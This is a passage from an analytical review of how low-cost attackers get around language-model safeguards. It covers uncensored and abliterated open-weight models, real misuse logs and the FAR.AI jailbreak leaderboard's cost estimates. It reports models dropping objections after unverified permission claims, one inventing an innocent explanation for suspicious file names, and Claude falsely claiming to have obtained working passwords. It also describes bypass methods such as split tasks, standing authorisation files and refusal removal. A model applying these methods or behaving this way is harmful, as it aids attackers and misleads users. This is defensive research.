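All of these figures are discovery costs, and most attackers need to pay only the reuse cost. Volkov noted that an adapter that removes refusals is smaller than 100 megabytes and that anyone can attach it to their own copy of the model. He also found that a high-quality altered version of Llama 3 70B was publicly available 20 days after the original model's release.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular each had at least 2.6 million downloads, so together they accounted for at least 14% of the total. The number of people who downloaded them is unknown, because one person or program can download a model many times.

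10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, most of them suited to ordinary computers. Deleting an original does little to limit access, because copies remain on other accounts and websites. The totals are approximate because a language model did the sorting and nobody checked a sample by hand.

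Much of the recent growth followed the release of Heretic, a free tool that reduces abliteration to a single command. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before it appeared in late 2025, and an average of about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Heretic accounted for just over half of the new models in early 2026, so people also seem to have made more models with other methods, although some listings don't identify the method.

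Someone who downloads one of these models doesn't need to know how to alter it, but does need a computer that can run it. About 41% of the listings are for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good laptop or gaming computer. A 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 gigabytes of GPU memory even when compressed, according to Lermen and colleagues, and few home computers have that much. People can also rent access. 10a Labs found that Venice.ai, a commercial service, charged $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored model.

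The quality of the downloads varies. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so many still refuse some of the time. Russinovich and colleagues tested publicly available abliterated models alongside their own. An abliterated Qwen3-8B was as good at mathematics as the original. An abliterated 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 scored 2% in mathematics, compared with 85% for the original, and did no better than guessing on a test of knowledge. The file may not have worked with the test software, but a novice could have the same problem. One automated judge marked about 90% of this model's answers to a set of harmful requests as successes, while another, StrongREJECT, gave it a score of 1%. Anyone surveying models with the first judge would have wrongly counted this one as dangerous.

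### Newer models and tamper-resistant training

The developer of a newer technique in Heretic claims that ordinary abliteration increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. The software ran 100 trials on each model to find the best edit, with a limit on how much the edit could change the model's ordinary output. He then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

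Refusal rates showed no consistent trend between older and newer models. After ordinary abliteration, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than that of the older model in its pair. After the newer technique, the range was from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one increase, for ordinary abliteration of OLMo, was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The results also depended on the requests used. The newer Gemma model resisted ordinary abliteration better than its predecessor only on requests for malicious code, and did worse on public test sets. These results apply to an attacker who stops after 100 trials, which reasonably approximates someone who runs the tool once with its usual settings. If the resulting model still refused some requests, that person could download a different one.

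Some developers and researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In the studies that Young reviews, the results look good against the attack that each defence was designed to stop:

- Training a model to keep refusing while researchers suppressed its refusal direction cut the success of that attack on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.
- Training a model to give longer, more detailed refusals limited the fall in refusals after abliteration to at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.
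- Planting decoy directions for the software to find cut the success of a Heretic attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make harmful fine-tuning fail, but an attacker with the weights can choose a different attack. Researchers tried 96 abliteration edits on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had defences against fine-tuning, and kept the most successful edit to each version. The attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% against the undefended model. If each edit took a minute, as the fastest of Volkov's alterations to a similar model did, all 96 would take about an hour and a half of GPU time, plus the time to test them. The defences made fine-tuning harder but added little to the cost of altering the model.

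The defences against abliteration may be weak against fine-tuning, since none of those results involved it. The success rates also don't show how much more an attacker would have to spend. A defence that stops a five-minute attack might fail after an hour, and Young notes that small changes to an attack can reverse a claim that a defence is durable.

One approach is to train the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests once attackers have removed its refusals. Like the wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues discuss, this would probably work better against novices than against people with domain skill.

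### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the text a model is first trained on. The methods described above mostly recover what a model has already learned, so they are of little use if it never learned the dangerous material. The attacker would have to find that material and train the model on it. This takes more training than the other methods and, more importantly, enough domain skill to identify what is missing and judge which sources are reliable. A low-cost attacker is likely to lack that skill, so filtering is a more promising defence against them than another layer of refusals.

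Lermen and colleagues pointed out, however, that filtering training data does not help where the same knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses. A developer might be able to leave out specialised work on dangerous viruses without most users noticing, but a model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities is a poor programming assistant. An attacker who finds a document that was filtered out can also paste it into the prompt and ask for an explanation, without retraining the model.

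### The weakest adequate model

Altered models also limit what the safeguards on hosted models can achieve. If an open-weight model can do a task, an attacker whom a hosted service refuses can use an altered copy of it instead, so the refusal prevents little. By this argument, hosted safeguards matter only for tasks that open-weight models can't do.

Hosted safeguards then protect only until open-weight models catch up with hosted ones. If that took four months, for example, the safeguards would keep each new dangerous ability from low-cost attackers for about that long. The delay could still be valuable. If the ability is finding flaws in software, companies could use the time to find and fix the flaws first.

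The argument assumes that attackers know about the alternative and will bother to switch. Most of the novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment responded to a refusal by rewording the request, and many people probably never try anything else. Convenience also seems to matter more than supply. 10a Labs found that new applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic existed, around the time Ollama, a program for running models at home, was making them much easier to install. Refusals by hosted models can therefore stop some people who could have switched, but will probably stop fewer as switching gets easier.

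A single figure for the lag can also mislead. The best open-weight models may be only months behind the best hosted ones, but someone with only a laptop can't run them and has to use a much weaker model. Filtering could lengthen the lag in biology without affecting it in programming. If removing the safety training damages the model, the attacker is further behind than the original model's test scores suggest.

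The weakest adequate model can also be a hosted one. The literary disguises described earlier worked far more often on some companies' hosted models than on others'. If one company's model refuses a request, the attacker can immediately try another company's.

Attackers may also be able to divide a task between models. A hosted model could solve the difficult parts that look harmless on their own, while an altered open-weight model handles the parts that would trigger a refusal. Refusals then might not stop attackers from completing even tasks that are too hard for open-weight models alone. But each request to a hosted model gives the company running it a chance to notice what the attacker is doing.

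## Records of real misuse

Offenders sometimes leave records of what they asked a model and how it answered. These records cover people with real criminal motives, whom researchers cannot recruit for experiments.

On 4 August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of offenders' prompt logs. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos collected the offenders' logs, along with instruction files, attack programs and stolen data. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the offenders had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes. Talos describes the collection as significant but doesn't say how many offenders or conversations it includes.

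Some of these people used a model to write malicious software, and others used one to run scams on a larger scale. Many were looking for security flaws, which can be honest work, since companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws. Talos thought at least one was a legitimate researcher but often couldn't tell whether the others were.

### Unverified claims of permission

Talos found no elaborate encoding or technical tricks. Most of the time the user simply claimed to be allowed to do something, and the model complied. The common methods were:

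- claiming to own the computers under attack
- describing a real attack as a hacking contest or a bug bounty
- splitting a job across sessions and files, so that no single request looked harmful
- writing a general authorisation into a file that the assistant reads at the start of every session
- replacing openly malicious words with neutral ones

One fraud operator, probably Russian-speaking, wrote into the model's memory that all targets were approved in advance, and so didn't have to repeat the claim in each new session.

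A user's claim to own a server changes what they are asking for, because testing your own server is legal and testing someone else's usually isn't. The flattery and deadlines in the persuasion experiments described earlier only put pressure on the model. The model can't check a claim of ownership from the conversation alone. If 99 out of 100 people who make the claim are telling the truth, a model that refuses them all turns away 99 legitimate users to stop one offender. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support professional security researchers.

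Claims of permission worked differently in two of the cases. In one, an operator who seemed to know little about programming wanted tools for a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many devices flood a target with traffic. The operator said they were testing the protection on a home network, and after some questions about the target, the model wrote the tools. The operator later mentioned Android televisions, and seemed to already control nearly 2,000 of them. The model then began to object, and kept objecting while the operator insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines, but it had already supplied the basic tools.

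The late refusals still had some effect. A skilled programmer could have finished the job alone, but this operator had to persuade the model again for every repair. A refusal halfway through a project may therefore hinder unskilled people more than skilled ones.

The other operator knew the bulk email business well but left nearly all the programming to the model. Their system, which could handle tens of millions of addresses, sent real messages to old ones to find out which still worked. The messages announced an update to an account that many recipients had probably never had. The model wrote that this was "phishing-adjacent" and that the subject lines were misleading. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of a website they owned. The model accepted this without evidence and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also made up an innocent explanation for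 why the address files were named after other businesses.

In the first case, the model received the incriminating information only late in the conversation. A safeguard that tracks where a whole conversation is heading, like the one Miah and colleagues tested, might have stopped the work sooner. In the second case, the model identified the problem but dropped its objection because of a one-sentence claim. A rule requiring outside proof for such claims might have helped, but more context would not have.

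### What the offenders achieved

Talos concluded that an offender's existing skill largely determined what they gained from a model. Novices produced tools that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them. Skilled users gained far more. For example, the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, which could break into a system and maintain access without human help. The operators compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that a model had refused a request.

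Most of the other cases fall somewhere in between:

| Operation | Skill, as Talos assessed it | Refusals in the records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk email | Intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate as a programmer | The model objected, then reversed itself | The system ran with constant faults, and Gmail began limiting its messages |
| Stealing passwords and keys from websites | Intermediate operator, novice to intermediate programmer | No conversations recovered | Data from 54 systems, out of a list of 9,180 |
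| Mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines | Intermediate operator, novice to intermediate programmer | No conversations about the mining tools recovered | Up to 582 machines mining at once |
| Testing Brazilian websites, perhaps partly with permission | Junior to intermediate tester, less experienced as a programmer | The model refused some requests and accepted others after a short claim of ownership | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, none of which worked |

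These people fall somewhere between novices and experts. They could run servers or email campaigns but programmed poorly, and the model wrote their code. In the earlier example of a harmful task with ten steps, help mattered most when it covered every step a person couldn't do alone. Someone who lacks only one of the necessary skills may therefore gain more from a model than a complete beginner would.

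Talos concludes that the safeguards accomplished little even when they engaged, which is harsher than its cases support. Two of the four cases in the table include no conversation in which a model could have refused the main task. In the Brazilian case, the model refused to run one exploit against a live website and declined to build a page for stealing passwords. Models also often demanded proof of authorisation from some apparent novices who were hunting for flaws. Another operator, attacking apps on the messaging service Telegram, spent a long time arguing with a model before switching to an uncensored one, as the substitution argument predicts.

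It is fairer to call the safeguards inconsistent than absent. For a hosted service, that may be nearly as bad as having none, because someone who can open a new conversation after each refusal needs the model to comply only once. But inconsistent safeguards still offer some protection, especially against people who give up early.

### Cases from developers and Amazon

AI developers can see conversations that offenders never make public. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person in the UK who used Claude to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The person offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. Anthropic says the person seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude.

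This is one of the clearest published examples of an unskilled person producing a dangerous tool. However, Anthropic lists prices but no sales or victims. It also doesn't explain how the seller got Claude to cooperate, so the case doesn't show how much extra effort Claude's refusals required.

A more active criminal in the same report used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. In an instruction file, the criminal falsely described the work as authorised security testing under support contracts. Talos later found the same combination of an unverified claim and a standing instruction.

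Some misuse doesn't require getting past a refusal. Anthropic also found North Korean workers using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, to earn money for the state. Most of their requests were for ordinary programming help, and others were for help with job interviews. Almost none of these requests looked harmful, so Claude had little reason to refuse them.

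AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports a larger campaign by an attacker Amazon's investigators considered unsophisticated. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker looked for devices that were reachable from the internet and had weak passwords and no second login step, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

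According to Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026), the attacker moved on to easier targets when they met stronger defences. AI let them try a simple method in many places, which fits Talos's view that AI doesn't turn a novice into an expert. OpenAI's disruption reports, published since 2024, mostly describe offenders using the company's models to speed up familiar methods.

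In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic draws the stronger conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One of its main examples is a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. The activist exploited a previously undocumented WordPress flaw and built a search engine for the stolen personal data.

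Talos and Anthropic may disagree partly because they studied different people. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse, so they include people who achieved a lot. Talos studied whatever offenders had left exposed, including projects that barely worked. The activist's initial skill is also hard to judge, because a finished program doesn't show how much of it the activist could have written alone.

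Anthropic's 2026 cases also show that an account ban may be only a minor setback for an offender. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false news stories, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wide audience. Earlier calculations assumed that a ban ended any chance of further success, but someone who can open another account faces only the added effort and expense of doing so.

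### A state-backed group with a simple cover story

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack by a well-resourced group. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

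To get Claude to take part, the operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked ordinary on their own. Talos's list includes both claims of permission and split tasks, and the extortionist with 17 victims told much the same lie.

A simple prompt therefore doesn't show that its author is unskilled. Someone who read only the cover stories couldn't tell the state-backed group from the less skilled people in Talos's logs. The group's skill lay in its custom software, which coordinated many copies of Claude, and in the group's ability to check their work. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A professional team could catch these mistakes, but a novice might miss them.

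In its 2026 discussion of biological misuse, Anthropic says that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because more capable people hide it. Plausible requests are harder to interpret because they could come from almost anyone.

The espionage case also doesn't show the limit of what the group could have done. An attacker has no reason to use a difficult jailbreak if a false job title is enough. Records of successful attacks therefore show how much effort was enough at the time, not how much the safeguards could withstand. If developers required proof of permission, a state-backed group could set up a convincing front company or try a technical attack, while many of the people in Talos's logs would probably have fewer alternatives.

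### From shared prompts to shared tools

Early jailbreaks spread mainly as text. In *"Do Anything Now"*, first circulated in 2023, Shen, Chen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The prompts tended to be longer than ordinary ones, and many told the model to play a character without restrictions. A small number of users kept improving them over several months. Anyone else could copy the result, as most of the self-rated experts in Yu and colleagues' experiment did.

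The models in that study are long out of date, and prompts written for them may no longer work. But Talos's logs suggest that many offenders don't need copied prompts, because claiming to own a server takes no special knowledge of language models.

People now also share software that automates much of an attack. Anthropic found that several offenders had used PentAGI, a publicly available framework for running AI agents that test or attack computer systems. It says that such frameworks reproduce much of the structure GTG-1002 built. A framework that gives each agent a small task also hides the overall purpose from each agent, which makes a refusal less likely whether or not the user knows this. Someone who only knows how to install a program can therefore use a method that once took a well-resourced team to develop.

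Others sell the circumvention as a service. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some of them worked on viruses. The developers knew these customers were sensitive to Claude's refusals, so when Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to another company's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days.

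Like the chemist described at the start, the scientists on this platform had years of training in their subject. They didn't need to learn anything about jailbreaks, because somebody else had built the workaround into the product. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. But the case shows that testing what such people can do with their own prompts would understate what they can get through an intermediary.

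### People missing from the records

None of these sources can show how often safety training works. Suppose 10,000 people ask a coding assistant to help with a crime, and 9,000 of them give up after a refusal. The other 1,000 build something, and 20 of those leave their files exposed on a server. The people who gave up have no attack program and probably no server, so researchers who search for exposed servers will find only people who got help. That would still be true if only 1,000 people had given up. Talos recovered some refusals, so its collection is slightly less one-sided, but abandoned attempts are probably much rarer in it than in real life.

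Carelessness also affects which attackers appear in the sample. Security Boulevard reports that Amazon's investigators could see the firewall attacker's plans and programs because the attacker had stored them on a publicly accessible server. People who make such mistakes may be less skilled than those who don't. If so, the exposed records are more useful for studying low-cost attackers but less useful for judging AI-assisted crime as a whole.

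Developers' records have different gaps. A developer sees only its own service and can usually only guess what happened elsewhere. Some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their conversations, and the virology platform used one to hide its traffic. An offender using stolen access keys looks like a legitimate customer. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys.

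Publishers also choose which cases to report. Security companies sell protection, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise weaknesses in models' built-in safeguards. Developers have a reason to emphasise the operations they stopped, and they can't describe the ones they never noticed. These motives don't make the cases false, and many include technical details that other investigators can check. But a striking case is more likely to be published than a hundred failed attempts by people who typed a crude request and gave up when the model refused.

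The closest figure to a success rate in these reports covers a single offender. Anthropic says that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing tools to spy on people in Iran. The safeguards worked less reliably when the user split the work into smaller pieces, and the user still ended up with working components for a spying program. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the split requests, though that figure would matter more.

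### Data that would provide a rate

A developer could estimate a refusal rate by drawing a random sample of conversations, including those that ended in a refusal. If one conversation in 10,000 sought help with a crime, a sample of a million would contain about 100 such conversations. If the model had refused in 60 of them, the true refusal rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Those 100 would be hard to find, because an automated judge that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would add about 1,000 false cases. People would have to check everything it flagged. They would also need to test users' claims that they had permission, for example by checking who owned the target website.

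Anthropic has done something similar on a small scale. It searched 30 days of activity associated with research institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group, it gives a better sense of proportion than a collection of striking cases. Counts of the projects that sought prohibited help and those that received it would make it possible to calculate rates.

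For low-cost attackers, the more useful figure is the share who eventually get what they want, along with how many attempts and hours they need. To calculate it, a developer would have to link each person's conversations across sessions and accounts, and judge whether the final answer was usable. It would also need help from other companies to find out what people did after they left its service.

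Police records could fill part of the gap. Investigators could take everyone charged with computer crime in one place over one year and examine the AI logs on their devices, whether or not the charge involved AI. That sample would include offenders who asked a model for help, failed to get it and committed the crime some other way. It would leave out people who gave up on the crime because a model refused, and only the developers' logs could show how many of them there are.

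## Random search compared with an expert on the same models

Offenders' records come from different people attacking different targets, so they can't show how much an attacker's skill matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, makes a more controlled comparison. In June and July 2026, a script and an experienced red-teamer attacked the same models with the same collection of tricks. The script combined the tricks at random, while the red-teamer chose the combinations.

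### How the test worked

The researchers gathered 67 jailbreak components, mostly from papers, code repositories, forums and social media. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as a gap in a document for the model to fill. Another 21 are additions such as an invented persona, 17 convert or encode the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The researchers rewrote most of these because they expected developers to have patched their models against widely shared prompts. The components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

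The script assembled 1,000 combinations, spread evenly over the core strategies. The red-teamer assembled 500, also spread evenly, but used experience to choose what to add to each strategy. The red-teamer didn't tailor these choices to any model or subject.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were plainly harmful. The other half were technical requests, with no stated bad intent, for information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed them.

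Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if at least half succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests in the domain, again requiring at least half to succeed.
3. They ran what was left on all 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

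A combination counted if it passed in at least one domain. As a baseline, the researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak.

| Model | Plain request, ten attempts: requests that succeeded, out of 360 | Random search: universal jailbreaks, out of 1,000 | Expert: universal jailbreaks, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
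| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who could only repeat the question would have got almost nothing from any of these models. One who had the components but chose among them at random would have needed to try about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations usually worked on the first or second try.

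Timm and colleagues estimate from the total counts that the expert had roughly a tenfold advantage. But the expert had half as many combinations, so the advantage per combination was about twelvefold on Grok 4.5 and 26-fold on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in how well the attacks worked. For example, if most random combinations succeeded on 60% of requests and most of the expert's on 80%, nearly all of the expert's would pass the 75% threshold and few of the random ones would.

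The expert's skill would also be easy to pass on. A novice who copied one of the 500 combinations at random would have had a 77% chance of getting a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, the same as the expert.

### The same weak points

Random search and the expert tended to succeed against the same models in the same domains. For the two models that failed, Timm and colleagues ranked the ten model-domain pairs by average attack success rate, once for each method. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that the expert was better at exploiting the weaknesses random search had already exposed, and did not find different ones.

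Much of the expert's skill consisted of knowing which components to leave out. The five that the expert favoured most relative to random search all raised the success rate, while five that the expert left out made little difference or lowered it.

However, the design made agreement likely. The expert had to use the same components as the script and give each core strategy the same share of attempts, so they could not try an entirely new kind of attack. Ten pairs from two models are also a small sample.

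The expert broke both models that random search broke, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at the level of whole models, this study doesn't support the worry that expert tests miss low-cost attacks. Testing with either the expert or the script alone would have shown a developer that both models were vulnerable, but a developer who used only the script would have badly underestimated how easily a skilled person could exploit them.

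However, this comparison can't test the usual worry that experts spend their time on elaborate attacks and never try simple ones, because FAR.AI's expert was told to build attacks from simple, mostly public parts. The averages also don't rule out that the expert missed some effective attacks. A component that is useless in most combinations may be essential in a few, and a script will sometimes try combinations that an expert would dismiss.

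### Who the two attackers represent

Random search is a poor model of a novice. The script picked at random, but from techniques that experts had found, rewritten and programmed to work together, so it is closer to a novice who has obtained someone else's tools. Most of the novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment began with no technique at all.

The comparison also relies on a single red-teamer. Another expert might have chosen better or worse combinations, and the published confidence intervals don't cover that variation. The red-teamer had to choose the combinations in advance, whereas experts normally read a refusal and change their approach. The 77% and 46% therefore measure how well one person's general knowledge worked without feedback. That person could probably have done better by concentrating on a single model.

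### How the study arrives at $58 and $278

FAR.AI's headline prices are averages for random search. The researchers divided what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives a total search cost of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

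An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so an appendix also estimates the cost to someone who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103. That is enough to give an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that really works 85% of the time, and only a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time. The estimate is then

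expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor

The redundancy factor corrects for near-duplicates. The overlap between two combinations is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every combination has. If n jailbreaks count equally and the average overlap between pairs is r, the factor is 1 + (n − 1)r. For ten jailbreaks, it is 1 if no pair overlaps, 5.5 if each pair overlaps by half, and 10 if all ten are identical.

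Finding a universal jailbreak by this method costs $102 to $206 per domain on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology, where random search found none on either model. Skipping the eight-request check multiplies the cost by about 5 to 11.

The correction for near-duplicates is hard to justify when estimating an attacker's effort. If 63 of 1,000 combinations work, each random pick has a 6.3% chance of success, whether the 63 are variations on one trick or 63 separate tricks. Near-duplicates matter more to the developer, who may be able to remove many of them with one patch. The simple average is therefore probably closer to the effort random search takes, while the corrected figure is a better measure of how much the developer has to repair.

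The choice of method also affects which domain looks cheapest to attack. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with a simple average of $24. By the corrected method, cyber is the most expensive of the model's four vulnerable domains, possibly because the successful cyber attacks resembled one another. FAR.AI also claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain, which contradicts the result for biology.

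### Costs left out

The price per attempt covers the model's input and output text at the company's API rates. It leaves out the work of collecting and rewriting the components, programming the toolkit, preparing the requests and checking the judge. Timm and colleagues say they assume an attacker who already has these tools.

If building a similar toolkit took 200 hours, it would add $4,000 at the $20 an hour used in earlier examples, which is more than the entire random search on Grok 4.5 cost. An attacker who downloaded the toolkit would avoid this cost, and Fang and colleagues showed that AI agents can now do part of the programming. The announcement's description of a "low-effort attacker" is accurate only once the toolkit exists.

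The formula also leaves out the risk of losing an account. Finding the first universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 takes 16 combinations, each tried on the 40 first-stage requests, for a total of 640 harmful requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro takes over 2,200 requests. A company that monitored for such behaviour might close the account long before then.

In other respects, the figures may be too high for a low-cost attacker. An attacker who wants the answer to one question doesn't need a technique that works on three quarters of a domain, or 103 tests to confirm that it does.

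### What finding nothing establishes

For models where 1,000 random combinations included no universal jailbreak, the study puts the minimum cost of finding one at about $14,200. By the zero-success bound explained earlier, the 95% upper bound on the share of combinations that are universal is about 0.3%, and $14,200 is what the search would cost if the share were that high.

This is a bound on the average cost of random search with these components. A lucky attacker could succeed on the first try, and a different method might be much cheaper. Under this bound, up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations (0.3%) could still be jailbreaks.

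The $14,200 figure is puzzling because it is the same for all four models wherever random search found nothing, with or without the eight-request check. The formula depends on each model's prices and on the number of attempts per combination, so the costs should differ. The figure is best treated as a rough indication that random search would be expensive.

The results also reflect each company's safeguards as a whole, not only its safety training. Anthropic's service rejected every plain request to Claude Fable 5 before the model began to answer, so the test doesn't show how well the model's own refusals would have held. Similar blocking probably explains much of the result in biology, where Google's service rejected at least 97% of plain requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's rejected more than 80% of those to Grok 4.5. On explosives, where neither service blocked any plain requests,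 random search broke both models.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. OpenAI's service blocked almost none of the plain chemical requests in advance, so something later in the process stopped the attacks. That could have been safety training or the output classifiers that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes.

### Jailbreaks that the judge missed

Three automated checks, all run on a small OpenAI model, scored each answer for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a jailbreak. Five FAR.AI red-teamers then labelled 600 answers by hand. Compared with their labels, the automated checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

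Errors on that scale make the 75% threshold harder to reach. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes on every attack, a combination that worked on all 72 requests would score about 76% and barely pass. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, a combination that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten of the expert's combinations did pass in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the counts for the two weaker models are probably too low.

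Missed jailbreaks are a less likely explanation for the zeros. The 600 answers included 200 chosen at random from attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review the labellers counted none of those 200 as jailbreaks. But both models were earlier than the two in the final test.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the jailbreak tax, the drop in answer quality caused by a jailbreak, shrinks to zero as models become more capable. They argue that developers shouldn't rely on poor answers to limit harm.

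### The universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol

The study excluded adaptive attacks because searching against a live model for each of the many combinations would have cost too much. Adaptive attackers have found universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's models.

According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6. The Institute developed some within hours, and they kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the Institute reported. The system card is dated 9 July, and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, so FAR.AI tried its combinations on a system that OpenAI had just repaired.

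Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, also mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't describe the method or its cost, and the jailbreak may be one of the Institute's. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he evidently doesn't regard his own organisation's result of zero as proof that the model is secure. They also mention an alleged, narrower cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which they say led the US government to shut down access to the model days after launch.

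GPT-5.5, the previous OpenAI model, allows a rough comparison of cost. The Decoder reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations on the same model and found no universal jailbreak. Even at $200 an hour, six hours of one expert's time would cost $1,200, far below the $14,200 that the random-search method gives for a model it can't break. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the Institute's test, so the two attacks may not have faced the same defences. Still, a high price for random search doesn't guarantee a high price for every attacker.

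OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks automatically and says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours doing so for GPT-5.6. A search that large would probably include cheap combinations of public tricks, which may be why FAR.AI's search found none that still worked.

Adapting an attack doesn't necessarily require an expert. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker responded to refusals. The success rate was higher in conversations for GPT-5.4 (24.68%, up from 2.74% with single messages) and Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%, up from 2.19%). But Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations, as Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes. Cisco also found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by about 45 percentage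 points. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting, so it may be easier to jailbreak at a lower one.

### Newer models and the developers' responses

In August 2026, the network security company F5 (2026) independently ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, matching FAR.AI's results at both extremes. But a later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 High third, so a developer's rank can change within a few releases. F5's attacks and scoring differ from FAR.AI's, and the table doesn't show whether Grok 4.7 would resist the same 1,500 combinations.

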